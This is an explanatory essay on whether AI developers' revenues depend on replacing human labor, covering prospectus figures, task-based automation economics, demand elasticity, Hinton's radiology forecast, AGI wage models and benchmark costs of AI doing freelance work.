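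Growth could close either gap quickly. Anthropic's revenue rose 47 percent from the second quarter to the third, and if the two companies' combined sales grew at that pace, they would pass $650 billion in less than five quarters. But Anthropic's growth was down from 144 percent the quarter before, and the company estimates that cutting its prices cost it about $600 million in third-quarter revenue. Lower prices raise revenue only if customers buy enough extra tokens to make up for the cut.

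### What the buyer does with it

None of these categories corresponds to replacing workers with AI. Anthropic's 11,900 largest customers paid an average of about $2.2 million each over the year to September, though a few very big buyers pulled the average up. A company could spend that much because it had laid off thirty people, or because its programmers were doing twice as much work.

PwC, a consulting firm that uses Claude and sells services built on it, reportedly cut an insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days. That could mean the underwriters now handle more applications, or that they are looking for other jobs.

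If all of Anthropic's revenue, $68 billion a year, came from replacing labor, and customers paid a quarter of what the same work would cost in wages, it would correspond to 3.4 million jobs' worth of work at $80,000 a job. This is an upper limit, and the true number is presumably much lower, but Anthropic's accounts cannot show by how much.

Usage records offer slightly more direct evidence of whether AI is replacing workers. Anthropic's *Economic Index* of September 2025 classified 77 percent of business use of Claude through its programming interface as automation, in which the customer hands over a task instead of working through it with the model. This is evidence that AI does some tasks, but not that employers need fewer people, since a company can hand over tasks and still keep all its staff. Determining whether employers need fewer people would require data on the employers themselves.

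### A market measured in wages

Link 6, the claim that companies are knowingly counting on labor substitution, depends on what they say and how they sell. Prospectuses are useful because they often estimate the *total addressable market*, the annual revenue a company would earn if it made every possible sale.

In August 2026, before Anthropic's prospectus became public, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was likely to tell investors its market was worth more than $30 trillion. *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more* (Dina, 2026) relays the Journal's explanation that the number was based on all the work AI models could do, and so on human labor instead of software budgets. SpaceX had given its investors a figure of $28.5 trillion. The 191 technology companies in a broad index of American shares had revenue of $2.4 trillion last year.

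The $30 trillion figure supports Hinton's view of where AI sellers expect their revenue to come from. It is too large to come from software subscriptions and equals about half of the world's labor income.

The $30 trillion estimate makes little sense as a revenue target. If AI sold for a quarter of the wages it replaced, $30 trillion of sales would mean replacing $120 trillion of wages, twice what all the world's workers earn. Even if AI replaced every worker, sellers would have to charge about half of the old wages to collect $30 trillion, and a lower price would bring in less. The estimate works only if AI costs nearly as much as people do, or if it does a vast amount of work that nobody does now.

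Companies also have a strong incentive to exaggerate such numbers. When Uber went public in 2019, it claimed a $6 trillion market by counting the miles people travel in every private car and on all public transport. These figures are better read as a pitch to sell shares than as a business plan, though it is significant that the pitch is now about wages.

Companies also warn investors about what could go wrong, in a section of their filings called risk factors. Anthropic's runs to 69,800 words and includes job displacement. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that such harms appear only as possible costs to Anthropic, and that the company doesn't mention deskilling, which is people losing skills because they rely on AI. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company also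 warns that AI could "concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries". Anthropic evidently regards large-scale displacement as possible. But lawyers put anything in this section that shareholders might later sue over, so listing displacement there is weak evidence that the company expects it and no evidence that the company wants it.

### Intending, expecting and profiting

The word "betting" fits companies that intend or expect their products to replace workers much better than it fits companies that make money whatever happens to their customers' payrolls. A company that intends to replace workers will design and price its products for that purpose, while one that only expects this outcome may regret it.

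The startup Mechanize plainly intends to replace workers. When it launched in 2025, it put its potential market at about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. So far, though, its income comes from within the AI industry, because it builds simulated tasks for training AI models and sells them to AI developers. The sellers quoted in the Senate staff's document, such as Artisan with its "stop hiring humans" slogan, are closer to employers' decisions about whether to fill a job.

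OpenAI's 2018 charter commits it to building artificial general intelligence that benefits everyone, and defines this as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A company could pursue that goal and still hope that people keep their jobs, but it would be hard to claim that it had never considered replacing workers. In March 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI had discussed charging $2,000 a month for agents that do well-paid office work, $10,000 for software development and $20,000 for PhD-level research. These prices make sense next to a salary, and the highest comes to $240,000 a year.

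Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects AI to replace workers. He told Axios in May 2025 that it could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years, and he presented this as a danger that governments should prepare for. However, Anthropic's prices are not tied to salaries. The company charges for tokens, plus $0.08 for each hour that a managed agent is active, so 2,000 active hours, about a year of full-time work, would add $160 to the bill.

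AI sellers also say their products help workers. Microsoft calls its assistant Copilot, which implies that a person is still in charge, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, distinguishes between automating tasks and eliminating jobs. Such statements are weak evidence, since a company has obvious reasons not to tell its customers' employees that it wants to replace them. Pricing is harder to fake, and a seller that charges per seat loses revenue when a customer dismisses people. Deloitte, for instance, has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, and under per-seat pricing each of them would bring the seller revenue.

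A company that charges by use has no such interest in keeping people employed. A customer's token bill may well go up if it halves its staff and gives the work to agents, but it may go up just as much if the customer keeps everyone and doubles its output. Anthropic gets 79 percent of its revenue from metered use, so it is fairly well placed to profit either way. Hinton's word "betting" is therefore accurate for the startups that sell replacements and for the AI developers' most ambitious goals, but too strong for how Anthropic currently earns its money.

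### Are the companies just afraid of falling behind?

Perhaps the people spending the money have no settled plan for earning it back. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw a higher risk in being too slow. Their remarks suggest that they fear losing the businesses they already have.

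AI developers also have a goal that comes before selling any particular product. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's core plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals without this. In 2019 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had no idea how it would make money and would one day ask its AI how to give investors a return.

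Hinton told Fortune that researchers are driven by curiosity, but "for the owners of the companies, what's driving the research is short-term profits" (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*). Short-term profit does not easily explain the spending, since three of the four hyperscalers have negative free cash flow and the data centers they are building may take a decade or more to pay off.

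Fear and ambition can explain why the companies started building, but the companies still have to repay their lenders. Meta needs the $27 billion a year whatever Zuckerberg's reasons were. If the developers do get AI that is better than people at most work, the obvious thing to sell is that work. The objection therefore does little to weaken Hinton's economics, but it weakens link 6 considerably, because a company that spends out of fear of its rivals is knowingly counting only on staying in business.

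### Is replacing workers only a sales pitch?

Other critics suspect that the talk of replacing labor is advertising. In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's boasts but treats them as cause for alarm. The socialist magazine Jacobin took up the argument in September 2026. On this view, when Hinton warns that AI will do everyone's job for less, he repeats what a startup would like employers and investors to believe.

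The suspicion is reasonable for much of the evidence above. Mechanize's $60 trillion and Anthropic's reported $30 trillion are both figures meant to help raise money, and a slogan about not hiring humans doesn't show that any customer has stopped hiring. Amodei's warnings also advertise how powerful his product is, even if he is sincere.

But link 6 is a claim about what sellers are counting on, and a sales pitch is good evidence of that. If Artisan tells employers they can stop hiring, it is trying to get paid out of the wages they save, whether or not its software is any good. Hype also can't explain all of the revenue. Customers who pay by the token can stop at any time, and these customers paid Anthropic more in the third quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 combined. They are getting something they value, though not necessarily a substitute for an employee.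 The criti-hype argument is much stronger against anyone who treats the pitch as proof that AI can do the work for less, or that employers who buy it will need fewer people.

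## When cheaper AI labor means fewer jobs, and who keeps the gain

Link 5 of Hinton's argument holds only if employers buy AI mostly to cut staff rather than to produce more. The AI sellers' accounts can't show whether employers do this, but economic theory can help identify which industries are likely to lose jobs.

Economists usually approach the problem through tasks. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) treat production as a set of tasks divided between labor and capital, meaning machines and software. Settling an insurance claim, for example, requires reading the form, checking the policy, judging whether the story is plausible and explaining the decision to the customer. Automation lets capital take over some tasks that people used to do.

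The immediate result is a *displacement effect*, since each claim now needs less labor. But claims also become cheaper to handle, and if that leads people to buy more insurance, the insurer needs more labor for the tasks that machines can't do. This is the *productivity effect*. Over time, employers may also create new tasks that people do better than machines, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the *reinstatement effect*.

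In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, automation always lowers the labor share, the fraction of an industry's income that goes to workers. It lowers the demand for labor only if displacement outweighs the gains from productivity and new tasks. They attribute the slower growth of US employment in the three decades before their paper to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker creation of new tasks, and slower productivity growth.

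### A rule for one industry

Simple algebra shows how strong the productivity effect has to be. Suppose AI removes a small fraction x of the labor an industry needs per unit of output. If sales stayed the same, employment would fall by x.

But each unit also becomes cheaper to produce. If labor is a share s of costs, the industry saves x × s of its costs in wages. It hands a fraction p of that saving to the AI seller, where p is again the relative price of AI. The cost of a unit therefore falls by

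x × s × (1 − p)

If competition forces firms to pass on the whole saving, prices fall by the same fraction. The *price elasticity of demand*, e, is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent, so sales grow by e × x × s × (1 − p). Taking away the labor that AI has saved gives

change in employment ≈ x × (e × s × (1 − p) − 1)

Suppose AI removes 20 percent of the labor per unit, labor is 60 percent of costs, AI costs a quarter of the wages it replaces, and demand has an elasticity of 1. Prices then fall by 9 percent, sales rise by about 9 percent, and employment falls by about 11 percent. To keep employment level, the elasticity would have to be 1/(0.6 × 0.75), or about 2.2. (The rule is an approximation for small changes. Without it, the fall is 12 percent and the break-even elasticity is 2.4.)

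The break-even elasticity depends on how much of the industry's cost is labor and how cheap AI is:

| Labor's share of costs | AI is free | AI at a quarter of wages | AI at half of wages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 3.3 | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| 60% | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

All of these numbers are above 1. If a 10 percent price cut raises sales by 10 percent or less, employment in the industry falls, even if the AI costs nothing. This supports link 5, because many products have elasticities below 1, especially those people already buy as much of as they want.

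The table also shows that AI only slightly cheaper than people is worse for employment than much cheaper AI. When AI costs 90 percent of wages, the break-even elasticity in an industry with a 60 percent labor share is about 17. Workers lose the tasks, but prices barely fall. Economists call this "so-so" automation.

The rule rests on several assumptions:

- Wages stay where they were, and the quality of the product doesn't change.
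- The relative price p includes the cost of checking and correcting the AI's work.
- Nobody invents new tasks for the industry's workers.
- Firms pass on all of their savings.

If firms don't lower their prices, sales don't grow, employment in the example falls by the full 20 percent, and profits jump. Hinton's prediction of "massive unemployment and a huge rise in profits" is therefore coherent, but it depends on employers facing little competition. If they compete, customers get much of the savings through lower prices, and higher sales preserve some of the jobs.

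The value of e applies to a whole industry. An insurer that cuts its prices can take customers from its rivals, so it may hire people while insurers as a group employ fewer. A growing company that uses a lot of AI is therefore weak evidence against link 5.

Elasticities also change over time. *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) uses two centuries of data on the American textile, steel and car industries to explain why each added workers for decades while it automated, then began to lose them. Demand was highly elastic at first. When cloth was expensive, most people owned few clothes, so they bought much more of it as the price fell. Once people had full wardrobes, further price cuts increased sales only a little, and the same kind of productivity growth started to destroy jobs. Job growth in cotton textiles and steel lasted a century or more, according to Bessen's summary of the research,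 *Automation and jobs*.

Bessen concludes that AI will probably shrink some industries and expand others, and that the main problem may be moving people between them. That seems reasonable, though the three industries he studied all make physical goods. Much office work, such as payroll, is only an input to something else, and a company won't process its payroll twice as often if the price halves.

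### Radiology

Hinton has already made one famous forecast about link 5, and it failed. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most.

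Ten years later, the United States has about 10 percent more active radiologists, according to the economist Christoph Herpfer, whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed in July 2026 for *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Employers had 7,469 radiology posts advertised in May, and about a fifth had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay rose 9 percent in 2025, to $571,000.

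Hinton explained his mistake in Big Technology's interview *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (8 June 2026). He gave two reasons. The first was that "health care is elastic". When AI helps radiologists read scans faster and more cheaply, hospitals do more scans instead of employing fewer radiologists. The second was that he hadn't known what radiologists do. He had based his idea of the profession on a former student who didn't much like people and had taken a job only interpreting scans. Most radiologists also discuss treatment with patients and other doctors, and some carry out procedures.

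Hinton's second reason is convincing, but the first is doubtful if "elastic" has its usual meaning. Reading is only part of the cost of a scan. If reading makes up 30 percent of that cost, and AI costs a quarter as much as the radiologist's time, the break-even elasticity is 4.4. Demand for health care is far less sensitive to price than that. In the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which gave American families insurance plans with different charges in the 1970s, a 10 percent cut in what patients paid raised their use of care by only about 2 percent.

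Hinton is probably describing something closer to a queue. Where patients are waiting for scans, a hospital that can read more scans will do more at the same price, and it will need all its radiologists until the backlog is gone. Demand was rising anyway as Americans got older and more of them had health insurance. Medicare and Medicaid, the two big public insurance programs, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read, so a hospital that left the reading entirely to AI would lose that income.

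The case therefore refutes the 2016 forecast but is a poor test of link 5. One would not expect pay to rise 9 percent in an occupation that had lost a large share of its work to machines. The rise suggests that x, the fraction of labor that AI has removed, is still small, and that demand has grown for other reasons.

Hinton has also kept more of his old forecast than the headlines imply. He told Big Technology that AI will eventually read "nearly all" scans, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky ones, and described himself as "way early". He said he didn't know whether there would be more or fewer radiologists than today.

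This is in tension with his point about elasticity. More scans mean more work for radiologists only as long as radiologists help read them. If AI reads nearly all of them, hospitals could do ten times as many scans without giving radiologists more to read. Radiologists' jobs would then depend on their other work, and on whether more scans lead to more patients who need it.

Extra scans need people to operate the scanners. Jones and a co-author write in a commentary, *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (2026), that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer radiologic technologists than a labor market of its size normally would. Both run training programs for this kind of job, so they have a reason to stress the shortage. They also worry that AI may take over the routine work on which beginners used to learn, so the occupation would survive but be harder to enter.

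Hinton's example of the opposite case is the call center. Demand there is "not so elastic", he said, and "AI will replace all of them". His claim about demand is very plausible. Customers don't complain about their phone bills more often when the company can answer more cheaply, and support is such a small part of the bill that they would barely notice the saving. When elasticity is near zero, employment falls by about the fraction of labor that AI removes.

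AI may not replace all of the agents. Hinton's interviewer objected that AI now handles the simple requests, such as resetting a password, and that the remaining agents spend longer on each call because a good conversation is valuable to the company. Longer calls would save some jobs, but a call center that gives three quarters of its calls to AI could keep all its agents only if the remaining calls took four times as long.

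Call centers are also a poor source of revenue, because agents earn so little. A radiologist earns 57 times as much as an agent on $10,000 a year, but the law, the queues and the job's other tasks have protected that salary so far. The occupations that matter for Hinton's argument both pay well and have inelastic demand, but he hasn't said which they are.

### Tasks and jobs

Nvidia's Jensen Huang draws a much more cheerful lesson from radiology. "The narrative about AI destroying jobs is exactly backwards," he told startup founders in July 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says AI is killing tasks, not jobs*. He argues that every job has a purpose that involves many tasks, and that AI can take over tasks without taking over the purpose. In his account, a radiologist's purpose is to diagnose disease, and reading scans is one way of doing it. The Decoder's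 *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls out tech leaders' "god complex"* reports that he sees software engineers the same way: their purpose is to solve problems, and writing code is a task. Huang also expects hospitals that process scans faster to admit more patients, and so to need more nurses and radiologists.

Huang says that AI creates jobs, and he accused other technology leaders of having a "god complex" when they predict mass job losses. He has a commercial reason to take this position, because Nvidia's sales depend on governments and the public tolerating the boom, but his argument still deserves an answer on its merits.

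Huang is right that occupations can survive AI, but his argument doesn't fully account for how many people they will employ. Suppose writing code takes up half of an engineer's week and AI does all of it. The purpose of the job survives, but a company with a fixed list of problems to solve now needs half as many engineers. It will keep the others only if it has more problems worth paying people to solve, which again depends on the elasticity of demand. Huang assumes it does have more. He may be right about software and health care, but the assumption would be strange for payroll or complaints about phone bills.

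Hinton and Huang both expect AI to read the scans and hospitals to do more of them, and both think radiologists will have other work. They disagree about how typical radiology is. Huang treats it as a model for "every single job", while Hinton thinks a lot of work is more like a call center. Hinton also doubts that the remaining tasks will stay out of AI's reach. He expects AI to become something like artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do everything people can do. One economist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that most jobs are reasonably safe as long as AI doesn't make that "quantum leap".

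### If AI can do the new jobs too

The employment rule applies to one industry at a time, and an economy can lose jobs in call centers while gaining them elsewhere. The labor economist Kathryn Anne Edwards accepts link 5 almost completely. In Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, she says companies will "absolutely" be able to operate with fewer people. But she calls it "borderline absurd" to conclude that tens of millions of people will never work again. If a firm that would have hired 200 people hires 20, the other 180 look for work elsewhere, and most of them find it as long as people keep spending money. Far fewer Americans make shoes than in 1905, but the shoemakers' descendants have other jobs.

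Hinton replies that a machine as capable as a person could also do the new jobs. Economists have modeled this situation, and their results support his main point but not his claim about unemployment.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) break work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines start with the tasks that need the least and move up the ranking as computing improves. On this view, a new job is mostly a new combination of old tasks. A "prompt engineer", who writes instructions for AI systems, decides on a goal, writes something, reads the result and tries again, all of which people did before AI existed. If machines can do every small task, they can do any job that combines them, which is a more precise version of Hinton's reply.

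The effect on wages then depends on whether the ranking of tasks by complexity has a top. If some tasks are always too complex for machines, and there are enough of them, wages can rise forever, because people move into those tasks and produce more with the machines' help. If there is a most complex task that people can do, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. Korinek and Suh based the dates in two of their simulations on Hinton's May 2023 estimate that AGI was 5 to 20 years away. In both, output grows about ten times as fast as in the business-as-usual simulation, and wages collapse as the economy nears full automation.

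Wages can also collapse with little warning. In one of their illustrations, the economy has ten times as much capital as labor, and wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80 percent of the tasks. Soon afterwards, wages drop by about 85 percent, even though people are still needed for some of the work. So many people compete for the remaining tasks that some have to do automated tasks alongside machines, and their pay falls to the cost of using a machine instead. Good wages today are compatible with Hinton's forecast, so the forecast is hard to test in time to act on it.

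A common answer to this is *comparative advantage*, a principle the economist David Ricardo set out in 1817. Someone who is worse than you at everything can still be worth trading with, because your time is limited and you gain more by spending it on what you do best. For example, a brilliant lawyer who types fast still hires a typist. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss the AI version of this argument, in which even a superintelligence can't do all the work and so might leave some to people.

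*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can do every kind of work if it has enough computing power, and the supply of computing power keeps growing. (This is the Restrepo of the task model, and he has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.) If AI and people each specialized, AI's part of the work would keep expanding while the human part stayed the same size and held back the whole economy. AI therefore ends up doing everything that growth depends on. In this economy, people can still find jobs, because their work frees computing power for other uses, but nobody will pay a person more than it costs to have AI do the same work.

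Comparative advantage guarantees a job at some wage, but that wage may be very low. If AI can do your work for $2 an hour, you can keep your job by accepting $2 an hour. Unemployment results if the minimum wage is higher than that, or if people would rather not work for so little. Neither model predicts mass unemployment by itself, since both assume that wages adjust until everyone who wants work has it.

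Restrepo also finds that total wages end up at least as high as before AGI, even though labor's share of income goes to zero. He reasons that workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce, so in a competitive economy they can't earn less than that as a group. Individual workers can still lose badly. The argument fails if the AI economy can outbid the zone for the land or energy it needs, although Restrepo expects AI to expand the supply of both.

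This is compatible with Korinek and Suh's collapse because the two results have different starting points. Restrepo compares wages after AGI with wages in an economy that has no computing power at all. In Korinek and Suh's model, full automation also returns wages to the level they would have had if nothing had ever been automated. That is a collapse for people used to working with two centuries' worth of machines, so Restrepo's theorem is much less reassuring than it sounds.

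The limit is also far off, by Restrepo's figures. He cites estimates that all the world's computers together can perform about 10^21 operations a second and that one human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18. At the lower estimate, eight billion brains perform 8 × 10^25 operations a second, 80,000 times as many as the computers can.

For investors in data centers, when AGI arrives matters more than whether it does. In 2023, Hinton estimated that it would arrive between 2028 and 2043. A server that a company installs in 2026 and uses for six years will be retired by 2032. If AGI arrives late in that range, today's chips will have to earn back their cost by doing work that doesn't require AGI, and the people they displace will still have other jobs available.

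### Who keeps the gain

So far, employers have decided what happens to jobs. But whether the investment pays off depends on how much of the saved wages reaches the companies that paid for the computers.

The insurer in the earlier example pays $100,000 a year for a system that replaces five clerks who together cost $250,000. If the vendor owns its computers and spends $30,000 a year running the system, it has $70,000 left to pay for the hardware. If a rival then offers the same service for $40,000, the vendor has to match that price and has only $10,000 left. The clerks are still out of work, and the insurer now saves $210,000 a year instead of $150,000, at the expense of the vendor's investors.

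Job loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the investment will pay off. AI could replace workers on the scale Hinton fears, and the companies that built the data centers could still write off much of the facilities' value.

The danger is greater because the hardware is a sunk cost. Once a data center is built, its owner does better to run it at any price above running costs than to shut it down. If running costs take up 30 percent of revenue at today's prices, competition could push prices down by up to 70 percent before owners had a reason to shut down, and a drop that large would leave nothing for the capital charge. Something similar happened to the telecom companies that laid optical fiber in the late 1990s. Several went bankrupt, and the fiber carried other people's internet traffic for years.

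Anthropic's price cuts in 2026 show that competition already has some effect, although the company's revenue kept growing. Sellers are partly protected from it as long as computing power is scarce, or if one company's model is clearly better than the others. Korinek and Suh expect computing power to earn very high returns at first. Once companies have built enough of it, they expect it to earn the same return as any other capital, but they say this may take a long time.

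The capital charge already includes an ordinary return, so earning an ordinary return would be enough to cover it. Restrepo's prediction that nearly all income will go to the owners of computing power doesn't imply a higher return. The owners would receive so much because there would be an enormous amount of computing power, and each dollar invested might still earn only a few cents a year.

The table below uses the employment rule to show how the division of the gain affects jobs. AI again removes 20 percent of the labor in an industry where labor is 60 percent of costs and demand has an elasticity of 1. AI costs 10 percent of the wages it replaces if AI sellers compete hard, and 80 percent if they don't. Employers pass on all of their savings if they compete, and none if they don't. The revenue column ignores any growth in the industry's sales.

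| AI sellers | Employers | Who gets most of the saved wages | AI sellers' revenue, as a share of the industry's old costs | Change in employment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compete | Compete | The industry's customers | 1.2% | −9% |
| Compete | Don't compete | Employers | 1.2% | −20% |
| Don't compete | Compete | AI sellers | 9.6% | −18% |
| Don't compete | Don't compete | AI sellers | 9.6% | −20% |

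AI sellers earn eight times as much in the bottom half of the table, and employment falls by 18 to 20 percent there. A high price for AI leaves employers little saving to pass on to customers, so sales hardly grow. If the investment pays off through high prices for replacing labor, job losses will be close to the maximum for the amount of work AI takes over. But sellers can't simply choose this outcome, because if AI cost 80 percent of wages, many employers would decide the saving wasn't worth the trouble, and AI would take over less work.

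Employment falls by 20 percent in both the second row and the last row, but in the second the AI sellers collect very little, so layoffs are not proof that the bet is working.

### Who will buy the output?

An old objection to predictions like Hinton's is that unemployed people can't buy anything. On this view, companies that replace their workers also lose their customers, so they will surely stop before it goes too far.

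Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that firms won't stop automating, even if they can all see that it will reduce customer spending. In their model, several identical firms sell to the same customers, many of whom work for those firms. A firm that automates a task keeps all the wages it saves, but the resulting loss of customer spending is spread across all the firms.

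In their illustrative example, a task costs $100 in wages and AI does it for $30, saving $70. The displaced worker recovers 30 percent of the lost income from a new job or benefits, so their income falls by $70. They spend half of their income on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If seven firms share that loss equally, the firm that automates the task loses only $5. Now suppose fitting AI into this task costs $50. The firm still gains $15 ($70 − $50 − $5), so it automates. The other six firms lose $30 between them, which leaves the industry as a whole $15 worse off.

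Every firm makes the same calculation, whatever it expects the others to do. With a very large number of firms and these parameters, they automate twice as much as would be best for their joint profits, so owners lose as well as workers. A monopolist would not automate too much, because it would bear the whole loss of sales itself. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax on each automated task, equal to the damage it does to other firms. In their model, a universal basic income would support people's spending, but firms would automate just as much as before.

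The model is a good answer to the claim that companies will restrain themselves, but it is less good as a forecast. In the model, workers spend half their income on one industry's products, which makes sense only if that industry stands for most of the consumer economy. In the basic version, the owners spend nothing on those products. Firms also sell exactly as many goods as before, because prices fall until everything sells. The model shows that profits can fall, but not that goods would go unsold because nobody could afford them.

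The deeper objection is that the lost wages become income for the firms' owners and the AI sellers, who save more of it than workers would. More saving normally pushes interest rates down, which encourages other people to borrow and invest, and total spending recovers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept this objection for an economy without frictions, but reply that it fails when interest rates are already near zero or when displaced workers can't borrow to get through a bad period. They describe their result as a vulnerability in the economy, not a crisis that has already begun.

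Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, include interest rates and a central bank in their model. If policy doesn't react, automation moves income from workers, who spend most of it, to the owners of capital, who save most of it. Demand falls and the economy slumps, with high unemployment despite higher productivity. If the central bank does enough to keep everyone employed, the same automation produces a boom. Workers eventually consume more than before, because total output grows by more than their share of it shrinks.

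The central bank may not be able to maintain full employment as firms automate. At first, automation reduces firms' demand for labor, so full employment requires lower real wages. Employers rarely cut nominal wages, so the bank has to tolerate some inflation to bring real wages down. Later, weak spending by workers may call for interest rates below zero, which central banks can't easily deliver. Fornaro and Wolf suggest employment subsidies or lower taxes on labor, which would support workers' incomes and reduce employers' costs.

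The more revenue AI has to bring in, the more serious the problem gets. Suppose workers spend 90 cents of each dollar they earn, and the people who gain from automation spend or invest 50 cents of each dollar they gain at current interest rates. (Both numbers are guesses.) Replacing $2.6 trillion of wages, as in the earlier calculation for JPMorgan's $650 billion, would then reduce spending by about $1 trillion, or 0.9 percent of world output. Central banks have dealt with larger shortfalls. If the whole shortfall fell on the United States, it would exceed 3 percent of the country's output, about the size of a bad recession. Bain's $6 trillion would mean $24 trillion in lost wages and a shortfall of about 8 percent of world output, which no central bank could make up by cutting interest rates. AI sellers would then need record revenue from employers whose own customers were spending less.

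## Tests of whether AI does the work for less

The revenue and job figures so far are based on the assumption that AI can do the work for less (link 4). Researchers have tested this in two ways. Some test whether AI can replace workers by giving it a whole piece of paid work and judging the result. Others measure how well AI assists workers by following employees who use it in their normal jobs.

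### The cost of a finished piece of work

A cheap attempt is no bargain if most attempts fail, or if somebody has to spend hours checking them. The number to compare with wages is the cost of one piece of work that is good enough to use:

cost per finished task = (a + c) / s

Here a is the cost of one attempt by the AI, c is the cost of a person checking and correcting it, and s is the success rate. If one attempt in four succeeds, the customer pays on average for four attempts and four checks to get one usable result. Dividing the cost per usable result by W, the wage cost of the same work, gives the relative price of AI, including checking and failures.

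Take a report that an analyst writes in five hours at $60 an hour, so W is $300. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 has cost $8 per million tokens it reads and $40 per million it writes since November, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. If it reads 3 million tokens and writes 200,000, an attempt costs $32. Half an hour of checking adds $30. At a success rate of 50 percent, a finished report costs $62/0.5 = $124, or 41 percent of the analyst's wages. At 20 percent it costs $310, and the analyst is cheaper. (The prices are real, but the task and its token counts are invented.)

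The formula applies only if the employer can keep trying until an attempt works. In practice, a model that fails at a task once will often fail again, so an employer might try the AI once and give the failures to a person. The average cost is then a + c + (1 − s)W, or $212 in the example, and the saving falls from $176 to $88. The break-even point is the same, because this cost is below W exactly when (a + c)/s is below W.

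Checking an AI's work often costs more than running the AI. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested Fable 5.1 on 21 programming tasks, for a total of 63 runs. It solved 58 of the runs for a total of $75, or $1.29 per solved run. If a developer paid $90 an hour then spent 15 minutes reading each result, the cost would rise to about $26 per solved run, and free tokens would lower that by only $1.29.

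The formula omits two other costs: the damage from bad work that the checker misses, and setting up the system, which can matter most for a small employer. Svanberg and colleagues at MIT, in *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), were the first to ask which "exposed" tasks, meaning tasks that AI could do or speed up, were worth automating. They studied computer vision, software that interprets images.

"Beyond AI Exposure," a 2024 study of computer vision, gives the example of a bakery whose five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend 6 percent of their time checking ingredients by eye. A camera system could save the bakery about $14,000 a year, much less than the system would cost to develop and maintain. Across the US economy, the study estimated that automation would pay off for only 23 percent of the wages that employers spent on vision tasks. That figure is a poor guide to AI in 2026, because a language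 model needs far less custom work than those systems did, but it can still cost more to automate a task than to pay workers to do it.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether AI can replace freelancers, using 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork. The projects include animated advertisements, floor plans, jewelry designs and data analysis. The AI gets the client's brief and files and works alone. Human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

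Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes a test of AI agents on projects that freelancers had done. The projects took freelancers an average of 28.9 hours and cost an average of $633, though half cost $200 or less. When the test came out in October 2025, the best AI agent completed 2.5 percent of the projects to the required standard. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports completion rates of 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3 percent for Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

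Some of that increase comes from giving the agents bigger budgets and more help. The original agents could spend up to $30 on a project. The newer ones could spend up to $50, or $150 in Fable 5's case, and had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticized their drafts. The new scores are fair because an employer could use the same setup, but they cost more to achieve.

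The next table applies the formula to these results, assuming that each model spent its whole budget on every project. The last column adds $25 for half an hour of checking.

| Model | Budget per project | Success rate | Cost per accepted project, no checking | Cost with $25 of checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | $50 | 6.25% | $800 | $1,200 |
| Opus 4.8 | $50 | 8.33% | $600 | $900 |
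| Fable 5 | $150 | 15.8% | $949 | $1,108 |

Only Opus 4.8 costs less than the freelancers' average of $633, and only if nobody checks its work. The true costs are lower than these, since the Center for AI Safety set the budgets high enough that most projects would not use them up. Still, a client who sent every project to Fable 5 and paid freelancers to redo the failures would save about $100 per project in freelancers' fees (15.8 percent of $633). The client would save money overall only if computing and checking cost less than that per project.

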